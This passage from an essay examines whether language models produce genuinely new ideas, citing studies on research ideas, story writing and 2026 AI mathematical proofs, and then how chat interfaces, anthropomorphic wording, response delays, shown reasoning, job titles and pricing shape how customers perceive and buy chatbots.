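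The idea of creative ability doesn't depend on those word counts, but it faces a harder objection. A kaleidoscope reliably makes new and attractive patterns because somebody designed it to, yet we don't call it creative. It can't tell a good pattern from a dull one, so the child turning the tube has to judge when to stop. Someone who agrees with Gaut could say that intention contributes this judgment, since a creative person is trying to achieve something and recognises when they have done it. Pearson and colleagues point out that a chatbot can change its approach when a user says that its story isn't creative, but in that case the user did the judging. Their argument works better for a system that can pick out its own good ideas, and researchers can test whether a system can do this.

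### Eight million premises

*Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) starts from Young's line that an idea is nothing more than "a new combination of old elements". By that standard, a weighted random draw can easily produce new ideas. A common doubt about AI creativity is that a system drawing tokens from learned probabilities can only give back what it was trained on, but this confuses the parts it learned with the combinations it can make from them.

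Suppose a model makes up the premise of a story by combining one of 200 occupations, one of 200 places and one of 200 mishaps, all familiar from its training text. That gives 200 × 200 × 200, or 8 million, possible premises. If the training text contained 100,000 of them and the model was equally likely to choose any of the 8 million, nearly 99% of the premises it produced would not be in that text. One might be a beekeeper on an oil rig who has lost the only key to the medicine cabinet.

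Most of the 8 million would make poor stories, so a useful model has to favour the better ones. Pearson and colleagues regard this mixture of chance and control as a sign of creative ability, because pure rule-following soon becomes repetitive and pure chance produces good results only by luck. But favouring some choices makes repetition more likely. If the model picks its favourite occupation half the time, and does the same for places and mishaps, one premise in eight will combine all three favourites. The chance that two customers get the same premise rises from one in 8 million to about one in 63.

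Drawing text from predicted probabilities doesn't rule out novelty, but a model can easily give each customer something that is new to them and much the same as what it gives everyone else.

### Ideas on paper and in practice

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a model's ideas with those of experts. The study paid 49 researchers in language technology $300 each to write one research idea within ten days, on one of seven topics such as bias or mathematics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a matching idea on the same topic for each one. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style. In a small trial, experts could tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones only half the time, no better than guessing. Then 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

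The reviewers judged the AI ideas more novel and slightly less feasible, although the study was too small to confirm the difference in feasibility.

The system generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, and its instructions included the titles of its earlier ideas so that it wouldn't repeat them. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, only about 5% remained, or roughly 200 per topic.

Claude was also a mediocre judge of ideas. When Si and colleagues showed it pairs of research papers, one accepted and one rejected by a major conference, it picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. That is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the kaleidoscope comparison isn't quite fair. But when Si chose the best 49 ideas by hand from the same pool the system had used, only 17 were also among the system's 49.

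An idea can sound original because nobody has found out yet why it doesn't work. For a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 experts then scored the papers out of ten without knowing whether each idea came from a human or an AI.

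| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure at first, but lower by the end. The most secure result is that their scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas. It is less certain that they ended up worse. If we treat the 181 reviews as independent, the human ideas did significantly better on everything except novelty. But the reviews aren't independent, because four or five experts reviewed each project and a bad project will get several bad reviews. When Si and colleagues counted each idea only once, none of the final differences was statistically significant.

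Reviewers' scores before and after the work was done were only weakly related in most cases. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting beforehand even tended to seem less exciting afterwards. A customer who is thrilled by a chatbot's business idea is in much the same position as the first reviewers, judging it before anyone has tried it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so we can't use these scores to judge how good a current model's ideas are. The main lesson for advertising is that a company could truthfully say experts rated its model's ideas as more novel than human ones, and customers would still not know whether any of the ideas worked.

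### Better stories, more alike

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested the other kind of promise, that a tool makes its user more creative. In an experiment published in 2024, they asked 293 people to write a story of about eight sentences. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers who could get five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed, than those by people who worked alone. The writers who benefited most had done badly on a separate creativity test.

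This is decent evidence for the advertisers' claim, although an 8% improvement falls short of "infinite and unprecedented creativity". The AI ideas helped individual writers, but the stories written with them were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

Using several chatbots may not add much variety. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Also in 2025, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave people and a range of models the same standard creativity tests, and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's answers did.

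Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and post-training may narrow them further. Another team, led by Jiayi Zhang, argued in 2025 that human raters tend to prefer familiar-sounding answers, so training on their ratings makes a model favour the typical reply. The team also found that asking a model for several answers, with the probability of each, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for a single answer. The models could evidently produce more variety than they usually did, but few customers would think to ask that way.

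*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) applies the same concern to science. Instead of scoring ideas one at a time, it compares the spread of a model's research ideas with the spread of ideas in papers written by people. A thousand laboratories could each get a good suggestion from the same model and all run versions of the same experiment. The paper also cites evidence that language models reviewing scientific papers focus on technical soundness and give too little weight to novelty, so asking a second model to pick out the original ideas may not solve the problem.

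How much sameness matters depends on who sees the results. The woman who wants a condolence letter needs only one, and her colleague won't care that a stranger in another town received something similar. The similarity would matter if six people in the same office used a chatbot and the family received six letters that all mentioned the gentle hum of the hives. An advertiser looking for a slogan has even more reason to worry, because its competitors can ask the same question.

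### A code that nobody had seen

Experts' ratings and creativity tests are indirect evidence that a model can have new ideas. AI companies produced much more direct evidence in the autumn of 2026.

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 mathematical problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) calls that day "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history". The best-known result in Aaronson's field, the theory of computation, was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, are too hard to solve exactly. The conjecture implies that for a large class of such problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, which experts take to mean that no fast method can do it.

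Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote to him that evening that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of spreading out information so that a quick check of a few places shows whether the whole is in order. Moshkovitz called the new code "some alien craziness" and said it was neither the long code nor the short code that earlier researchers had relied on.

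Moshkovitz was well placed to judge whether the construction was new. She knew the earlier attempts well and had no reason to overpraise a model that had just beaten her to the result. These were first impressions, though, and she thought a proof using a more natural code might still exist. People were also making progress on the problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Their progress affects how far ahead of people the model was, but not whether its code was new.

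Some of the results also contradicted what experts had been saying, which is a good test of whether a model is only repeating its training text. One concerns how quickly computers can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. For large matrices, doubling the width multiplies the work by 2^ω. Mathematicians had shown that ω is at least 2 and at most about 2.37, and many thought it was 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post about the proof that followed in November, Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence" in that answer. OpenAI's model proved that ω is exactly 9/4, so doubling the width multiplies the work by about 4.8 rather than 4. A model that only repeated the most common answer in expert writing would have given 2.

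The October release also settled a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected.

### What Claude borrowed

The invariant subspace problem is the most instructive case for the idea of "new combinations". An invariant subspace is a line or plane that a transformation maps into itself, like the axis of a spinning globe, which stays where it is. In a finite number of dimensions (using complex numbers), there is always one. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether the same is true in Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional setting important in physics. In 2013, two mathematicians announced a proof that it is, but withdrew it after others found a gap. In 2023, another mathematician claimed to have proved the same thing.

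On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", which proves that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. It constructs a transformation that leaves no such subspace in place, apart from the two trivial ones. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how Claude found the proof. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction in one of OpenAI's October results, which dealt with an easier version. OpenAI's model had built its transformation from blocks and used a mathematical device to keep them apart. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small disturbances, and had its proof nine days later. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

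Claude took a recent idea, changed the part that didn't serve its purpose and used the result to solve a harder problem. Human mathematicians often work this way, and people don't usually say they are only recombining old ideas. People can also follow Claude's argument. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) successfully reran the proof in three separate checking programs and mentions that the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation of it.

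Whether the person or the model gets credit for such work depends partly on who writes the headline. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. The Associated Press, in the headline of *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), described the employee as solving the problem "with the help of AI". Aaronson (2026) credited the models in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a title that mocked people who call them parrots. Some readers missed the joke and scolded him for using a demeaning term. In both accounts a person chose the problem, but Alpöge could hardly have foreseen the proof, which runs to 17.4 million lines in computer-checkable form.

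### From proofs to slogans

These discoveries show that a system that generates text one token at a time can produce ideas that are valuable, surprising and new to everyone. If inventing a new code is only shuffling what people have already written, then so is the work of mathematicians. Hundreds of results in one release are also strong evidence of an ability, in Pearson and colleagues' sense, rather than a lucky accident.

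Someone who believes that creativity requires conscious intention can still say the models aren't creative. But that is a claim about whether the models have conscious intentions, and it gives a customer no reason to expect worse ideas.

The discoveries are much weaker evidence of new ideas in the slogans, stories and business plans that most customers ask for. Two of the discoveries came from internal models that customers couldn't use. Mathematics also has an unusual advantage, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts an argument only if every step follows from the ones before. A model can therefore find out that an attempt failed and try again without a person checking its work. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* in October 2026 that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made no publishable progress on roughly nine out of ten. That is still a great success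 in mathematics, where failed attempts use only computing time, but a chatbot customer sees one answer and has to judge it alone.

A program can check a proof, but not whether a slogan is funny or a poem is moving. Mathematicians had already decided which problems were worth solving, while a customer who wants a good subject for a novel needs help deciding what is worth writing about. A slogan also loses its value if a competitor is already using it, but a proof keeps its value even if another model finds the same one.

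To support a claim about everyday creativity, a company could give its product to a few hundred customers with similar requests, then report how often the customers got the same idea and how many still liked their idea a month later. This test doesn't depend on how much people will pay for art they know a machine made.

A talent for mathematical invention doesn't guarantee good writing either. Moshkovitz credited the Unique Games paper with a completely new code, but the same evening she complained that it was "so horribly written" that she couldn't read it without help from another AI model. For a novelist choosing a writing assistant, that complaint is more relevant than the new code.

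## How chat, job titles and prices make a model intelligible

A novelist looking for a writing assistant has some idea what one does and what a human one would charge. The language model behind an AI writing assistant is harder to categorise, because it can also summarise a contract, write a program to sort photographs and make up a quiz. A company selling something so general has to find a way to tell people what it is.

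### A product without a category

A kettle in a shop is easy to understand because anyone can see what it is for and compare it with other kettles. "A neural network that continues text" is an accurate description, but it doesn't name a task, and few buyers have anything to compare it with. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, $50 buys enough output tokens for about nine novels, but a novelist who has never bought text by volume can't tell whether that is a good price.

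Several companies made OpenAI's GPT-3 easier to understand by selling it for a single use. Jasper sold it to marketing departments as software for writing advertising copy, and the makers of AI Dungeon turned it into a text adventure game. GitHub used a relative of GPT-3 trained on code to suggest lines to programmers. Customers could compare these products with a freelance copywriter, another game or the autocomplete in their code editor. But a marketing manager who subscribed to Jasper might never learn that much the same model could explain a tax form.

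### Promises that coordinate people

Companies selling the general product often describe what it will become. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a body of research on the effects of such talk. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015) quotes Borup and colleagues' definition of expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". "Real-time" matters here because a promise about 2030 changes what people do now.

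Suppose a start-up says that software will soon answer most customer calls. An investor believes the claim and pays for engineers. A telephone company notices the investment and makes it easier for such software to connect to its system. A call-centre manager notices both and sets aside money for a trial, which gives the engineers real calls to learn from. They don't have to be certain about the future, as long as each expects the others to act. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which applies this research to essays from AI companies, says that a promise can attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to come true. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that some people are much better placed than others to start this process. A famous chief executive, for example, can do so more easily than the call-centre manager.

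Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a cycle in which a vague promise leads to specific requirements, the requirements justify funding for a project, and the project leads to a new promise. They contrast this with consumer products, where the gap between the promise and the product is usually smaller. Chatbots don't fit this contrast well. Subscribers pay now, as they would for any consumer product, but companies also tell them what the technology will do in a few years, as a laboratory might tell a funder.

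Promises can also fail. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, studied plans to transplant animal organs into people. They describe how people use the future "to marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty", but warn that technology doesn't reliably develop as people imagine. Conversation with computers had disappointed people before ChatGPT. In 2016, Facebook opened Messenger to chatbots and Microsoft promoted conversation as the next way to use software. Developers built thousands of bots, but many could handle only a few set requests, and the enthusiasm faded. Borup and Konrad observe that expectations can grow again after a collapse with almost the same content, and expectations for chatbots did so six years later.

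The theory is consistent with both a boom and a bust, so we can't easily use it to tell how much a particular promise mattered. For that, we need cases where the presentation changed more than the product did.

### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020 through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. It described the service as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface. Developers had to join a waiting list, which OpenAI dropped in November 2021. They also had to learn how to write their requests. For example, someone who wanted a condolence letter might paste in two sample letters and the opening of a third, so that the most likely continuation was the letter they needed. By March 2021, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications that used GPT-3, but most people had never heard of the model.

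ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022 and had a million users within five days. A few months later, OpenAI's researchers told *MIT Technology Review* that it was not much more capable on standard benchmarks than models the company already offered to developers. ChatGPT differed from the original GPT-3 in its training and availability as well as its chat window, so the chat window alone may not explain its popularity.

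The training made a large difference. In early 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that human raters preferred a post-trained version of GPT-3 to the original 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers first gave the original some worked examples, so skilled prompting could make up part of the difference, but most people don't have that skill. Access mattered too, since anyone in a supported country could use ChatGPT free in a browser.

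Two other releases show that neither good training nor a free chat page was enough on its own to attract the public. Two days before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI gave developers text-davinci-003, a closely related model with similar post-training, and few people other than developers noticed. Meta had put BlenderBot 3 on a free chat page for Americans in August 2022. It had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, but journalists wrote mostly about its strange and offensive replies, and it never became popular.

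If ChatGPT needed all of these things, we can't sensibly attribute a percentage of its success to framing. But the chat format itself showed people what to do, since nearly everyone knows how to ask a question, object to the answer and ask again. It also improved the product, because users could correct misunderstandings by replying. "Conversation" was thus an appealing and fairly accurate description of how to use ChatGPT.

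### "I", a name and a memory

A chatbot that takes turns, calls itself "I" and brings up last week's conversation seems to be someone, whether or not the company advertises it that way. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, found 17 kinds of human-like behaviour in ChatGPT's replies, including apologies, encouragement and references to its own thinking. They read 2,000 replies from a public collection of chats, along with answers to 100 prompts designed to provoke such behaviour.

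Some of these behaviours are hard to avoid. A chatbot can count as human-like even while denying that it is human, since the list includes "I don't have a personal name like a human". The researchers interpreted replies generously and chose half of the 2,000 replies because they contained words such as "I" and "you", so the list indicates how varied these behaviours are, not how common.

Users don't always want the more human version. Someone asking about an embarrassing rash, for example, may well prefer a chatbot that won't remember the conversation. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people felt less judged by a chatbot that said it couldn't remember them between conversations.

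*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested which qualities make people trust a chatbot. Its 115 participants, mostly students, each had 18 interactions with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0, more than 2,000 in all. Hidden instructions set the chatbot's qualities at a low, medium or high level. These qualities were warmth and competence for about half the participants, and cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) for the rest. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

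| Quality raised from low to high | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | No clear effect | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Affective empathy | +0.5 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Competence affected trust and usefulness far more than anything else did, and it didn't make the chatbot seem more human. But most of the gain came between low and medium competence, and the low-competence chatbot was deliberately made bad. Going from medium to high competence added only 0.3 points of trust, while going from low to medium warmth added 0.5. A company whose chatbot gives poor answers would therefore do better to improve them than to make it express sympathy, but one whose model is already good might gain as much by making it less cold. Warmth beyond the medium level added nothing measurable.

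People may have found the chatbot with cognitive empathy more useful because it was more useful, rather than because of its manner. A chatbot that works out what someone is worried about can give more relevant advice.

### Waiting as a sign of thought

Delays can also make a product seem more human. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a site that made them wait over one that gave the same results immediately, if the slower site showed the work it was doing.

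Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, tried something similar with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. They asked 240 people to do tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague, and used software to delay the first word of every reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.8 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, while those who waited longer rated them 6.1. Ratings of trust, and of how well the chatbot had understood the task, didn't change significantly. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

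A much larger test took place on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) relies on a cost-saving measure the site used. When a model had recently answered the same question, the site chose at random whether to generate a new answer, which appeared bit by bit, or reuse an old one, which filled the screen almost at once.

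When visitors preferred one answer to the other, they chose the reused answer over the new one only 22% of the time. The reused answers lost because of how they appeared on screen, not because they were worse. For 265 texts that visitors had judged in both forms, the same words won 57% of such votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to call the same text incorrect when it appeared all at once.

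This is strong evidence that presentation affects how good an answer seems, because the visitors were using a real service and didn't know which models they were judging. The reason is unclear. Text that appears gradually may look like effort, or it may just be easier to read than text that appears all at once. Instant answers also tended to appear beside ones that were still being written, which increased the contrast.

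Slow answers had no such advantage. When congestion made a model take longer than usual, its answer won no more votes, and each doubling of the first wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, which they otherwise did 22% of the time. Tan and colleagues found that a pause makes a reply seem thoughtful, but visitors to compar:IA can't see which model hesitated, because the site shows the two answers only once both models have started. The benefit in that study was also small, a third of a point of thoughtfulness, and few companies would want to lose follow-up questions for it.

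### Reading the "thinking"

Many chatbots fill the pause before a reply with a "Thinking..." message or with text that appears to show the model's reasoning. Cox and colleagues asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a personal problem, such as snacking late at night. Some saw a five-second panel in which the chatbot said it aimed to be supportive and non-judgemental. Others saw one that stressed expertise and evidence, and a third group saw no panel. The chatbot's instructions for generating advice were the same for all three groups.

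The supportive panel raised ratings of warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7. The expert panel raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100. One statement in that score was "The chatbot understood my needs", so the panel had much the same effect that advertisers hope to get by saying "it understands you". The researchers had separately asked GPT-4o to write the panel's sentence or two about the chatbot's values, so the text wasn't a record of how the chatbot had arrived at its advice. Neither panel significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed or whether people wanted to use it again.

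The working that a reasoning model writes out is different because it does affect the answer. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that this text improves answers but argue that we shouldn't read it as thought. They deny, for instance, that DeepSeek R1 has a sudden realisation when it writes "aha", since the only change for the next step is one more word in the text.

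Their best evidence comes from mazes. They trained some networks on mazes paired with a record of how a standard search program had solved them, and others on mazes paired with the record for a different maze. The second group solved new mazes about as well or even better, although the records they produced made no sense as accounts of the search. The length of a record was also an unreliable sign of a maze's difficulty. Given a grid with no walls, where the route is obvious, a network trained on difficult mazes often produced an extremely long record and still failed. A message that a chatbot "thought for 40 seconds" may therefore be a poor indication of how hard the question was.

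These networks had learned only to solve mazes. They show that such text can help a model without making sense to us, but they don't show that a commercial model's working is meaningless. If a chatbot writes down the wrong room size and then uses it to work out how much carpet to order, a customer who reads the working may catch the mistake. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages make sense to people, but they think this may be accidental and that nobody should rely on it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also show customers summaries instead of the original text.

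Whether such text misleads people is a separate question, which Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested with questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They paid 125 people, in five groups of 25, to judge whether an AI's answers were correct. Half were wrong, and the questions were too hard for most participants to solve themselves. We can work out from the published precision and recall figures how often each group accepted right and wrong answers:

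| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full working | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the working | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the working persuades people without informing them, and Kambhampati and colleagues cite the study as evidence that it makes people accept more wrong answers. The figures don't support this very well, because people who saw the working accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. The groups were too small for precise comparisons, but on these numbers the working helped. People who read it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so they needed to check them as well. The arguments for and against look more useful to a cautious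 buyer.

### Assistant, copilot, agent, coworker

Borup and Konrad point out that visions of a technology often contain a script, which sets out the parts users and developers will play. Job titles do this too. An assistant waits for instructions, while a copilot helps with work the customer still controls. An agent does a task on its own and returns the result, and a coworker has a set of duties, which makes the customer something like a manager.

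Prices have tended to match the role a product is given. GitHub began charging individual programmers $10 a month for Copilot in 2022, and Microsoft launched a Copilot for its Office programs in 2023 at $30 a month per employee. Both were priced as tools for a person who kept their job. When Salesforce launched its Agentforce customer-service agents in 2024, it charged for each piece of work, at $2 per conversation. Cognition introduced Devin as an "AI software engineer" that year and later sold access from $500 a month, which sounds expensive for software but is very little compared with an engineer's salary.

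The same model can fill any of these roles, so the title indicates more about what the product may do without asking than about how clever it is. Companies don't use the titles consistently. Microsoft has given the name Copilot to so many products, including some that contain agents, that it has become an umbrella term, which is how Borup and Konrad describe "nanotechnology", a name applied to research that already existed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives. The term would not suit advertising, but it makes clear that people are in charge.

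### Three prices for the same letters

Suppose a veterinary practice sends 200 condolence letters a month to people whose pets have died. The receptionist earns $20 an hour and spends 12 minutes on each one, so the practice pays $4 per letter, or $800 a month.

The practice could buy tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, a letter that needs 300 input tokens, 600 reasoning tokens and 200 tokens for the letter itself costs 4.3 cents, so the month's letters cost $8.60. It could instead subscribe for $20 a month, the price at which OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus in 2023. Or it could hire an "AI receptionist" from a company that charges $2 a letter, or $400 a month, which is half of what a person would cost. The letters might come from the same model in all three cases.

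The practice would compare the token price with other models' token prices, the subscription with its other software, and the AI receptionist with its human receptionist. At $400, the AI receptionist looks like a good deal beside $800 for the human one, even though $400 is 46 times the cost of the tokens.

The token price still partly resembles a charge for labour, as when a solicitor bills a client for time spent thinking. Three-quarters of the output tokens in this example are reasoning that the practice never sees. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) notes that such tokens make up a large share of what customers of reasoning models pay for. Kambhampati and colleagues add that customers have trouble auditing a charge for text that the company hides.

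Someone also has to read the letters. If the receptionist spends three minutes checking each one, and rewrites the 2% that are unsuitable, the comparison changes:

| | Price per month | With checking and rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $8.60 | $224.60 |
| Subscription | $20 | $236 |
| AI receptionist at half the wage | $400 | $616 |
| Receptionist writes every letter | $800 | $800 |

Whether the practice pays by token or by subscription now hardly matters, since most of the cost is the human receptionist's time. Paying by token would also require somebody to set up the software. The AI receptionist's promised saving of 50% has shrunk to 23%, and the practice gets that only if it cuts the human receptionist's hours or has other useful work for her.

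The practice could skip the checking and let four bad letters go out each month. Checking and rewriting cost $216 a month, or $54 for each bad letter caught. But one of the four might offer condolences for the wrong dog, and if the owner then takes the surviving dog to another vet, the practice will lose much more than that.

A price based on wages is also hard to maintain when competitors can buy the same tokens. In April 2025, four months after Devin went on general sale at $500 a month, Cognition introduced a plan that started at $20. The cheaper plan included much less work, but customers could now try Devin without committing to anything like a salary. *The Information* reported in March 2025 that OpenAI, by contrast, was planning to charge up to $20,000 a month for agents that could do PhD-level research, a price that makes sense only when compared with a researcher's pay.

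### Who answers for the mistakes

Some sellers take on part of the risk of errors by charging only for success. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, introduced a charge of 99 cents for each query its chatbot Fin resolves. But a query can count as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for more help, even if they gave up in frustration.

A human coworker can also be answerable for mistakes in ways that software can't. The receptionist can explain why she thought the dog was called Biscuit, apologise to the owner and take more care next time because she was embarrassed. If the AI receptionist gets the name wrong, it can generate an apology, but the practice still has to deal with the owner and find out what went wrong. The practice can complain to the seller, but the contract may well limit the seller's liability.

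Air Canada tried to use the coworker comparison in its defense after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued, as a Canadian tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered Air Canada to compensate the passenger. Treating the chatbot as a coworker wouldn't have helped the airline, because it usually can't escape responsibility by blaming a human employee either.

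## Whether the framing makes people more willing to buy

A company might persuade people to pay more for a chatbot by saying that it understands them, even though Air Canada couldn't escape blame by presenting its chatbot as a separate entity. None of the experiments tests this directly, and they support it less than companies or critics might expect, since both tend to assume that such wording works.

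### The missing experiment

The ideal test would use two advertisements for the same chatbot. One would say that the chatbot "understands you", and the other that it "predicts text" in reply to what you type. Each person would see one advertisement, chosen at random, and then decide whether to buy the chatbot with their own money. Both advertisements would have to list the same uses, such as drafting letters and explaining bills. If only one mentioned letters and it led to more sales, the extra information could be the reason, rather than the framing.

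People have little reason to answer carefully when asked what they would pay, so economists often use a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. Each person states the most they would pay, and the researchers then draw a price at random. Anyone who bid at least that much buys the product at the drawn price, and everyone else keeps their money. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the product is worth to you, because a lower bid could make you miss a price you would have been happy to pay, and a higher one could make you pay more than you think the product is worth.

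*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, used examples about weekly subscriptions to check that participants understood the bidding rule. Alice bids $3 and the price turns out to be $4, so she pays nothing and doesn't get the subscription. Bob bids $8 and the price is $3, so he gets the subscription for $3. The participants then bid for four models after talking to each one. Researchers could use the same procedure to compare two descriptions of a single model. They should collect bids before people try the chatbot and again a month later, because a description that persuades people to subscribe may not persuade them to stay subscribed.

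The test would need a lot of people. Suppose bids for a month's subscription average $10, with a standard deviation of $10. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference, or 50 cents, the number of people who must see each advertisement is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 0.50)² ≈ 6,300

An experiment on a few hundred people can fail to detect a 5% increase in subscriptions, but a company with millions of subscribers would still have good reason to care about wording that produced one.

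No published experiment appears to have tested whether people are more willing to buy AI described as understanding and creative than AI described as text prediction. The published experiments measure either how wording affects opinions or how something other than wording affects spending. In June 2026, Betty Li Hou and colleagues wrote in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that few studies had used controlled experiments even to measure how language affects people's views of AI. Companies could easily test the effect on sales on their own sign-up pages, and some may have, but they have little reason to share the results with competitors.

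### Sixteen imaginary products

Nanna Inie and colleagues came closest to testing whether the wording itself makes people more willing to buy. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, they invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two personal assistants, and wrote a human-like pitch and a plain pitch for each. Participants saw both products in a pair, one with each kind of pitch, and chose between them. Of the 954 participants, about 640 said which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use. The rest said only which would give its users better output.

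On personal trust, participants chose the product with the human-like pitch 2,544 times and the one with the plain pitch 2,441 times (51% to 49%). If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in seven (p = .14). The result was similar for which product would give better output.

The human-like pitch has at most a small effect on which product people choose, but the result doesn't establish that the effect is zero. A product's share of the choices was about 2 percentage points higher when it had the human-like pitch and its rival had the plain one than when the pitches were swapped. If we treat the choices as independent, the plausible range runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5, and a 5-point gain would be useful to a seller.

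The product itself mattered much more than the pitch. A shopping assistant called Shoppr beat its rival, WardrobEase, in 81% of choices when Shoppr had the human-like pitch and in 79% when it had the plain one.

Inie and colleagues did find a significant preference for pitches that used words for thinking, which may look like good news for companies that advertise understanding. But they ran the experiment twice and swapped the types of wording between products the second time. The counts they published for each product give these shares:

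| Products | First wording | Chose human-like pitch | Second wording | Chose human-like pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders and personal assistants | Thinking | 56.5% | Acting | 55.0% |
| Driverless vehicles and drones | Acting | 47.3% | Biology | 49.2% |
| Legal and health advice | Biology | 47.6% | Communicating | 51.1% |
| Tutors and shopping assistants | Communicating | 51.6% | Thinking | 49.8% |

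People still preferred the human-like descriptions of the recommenders and personal assistants when the wording changed from thinking to acting. Words for thinking gave the tutors and shopping assistants no advantage. Inie and colleagues suggest that people may like human-like descriptions of certain products, whatever kind of human-like language is used.

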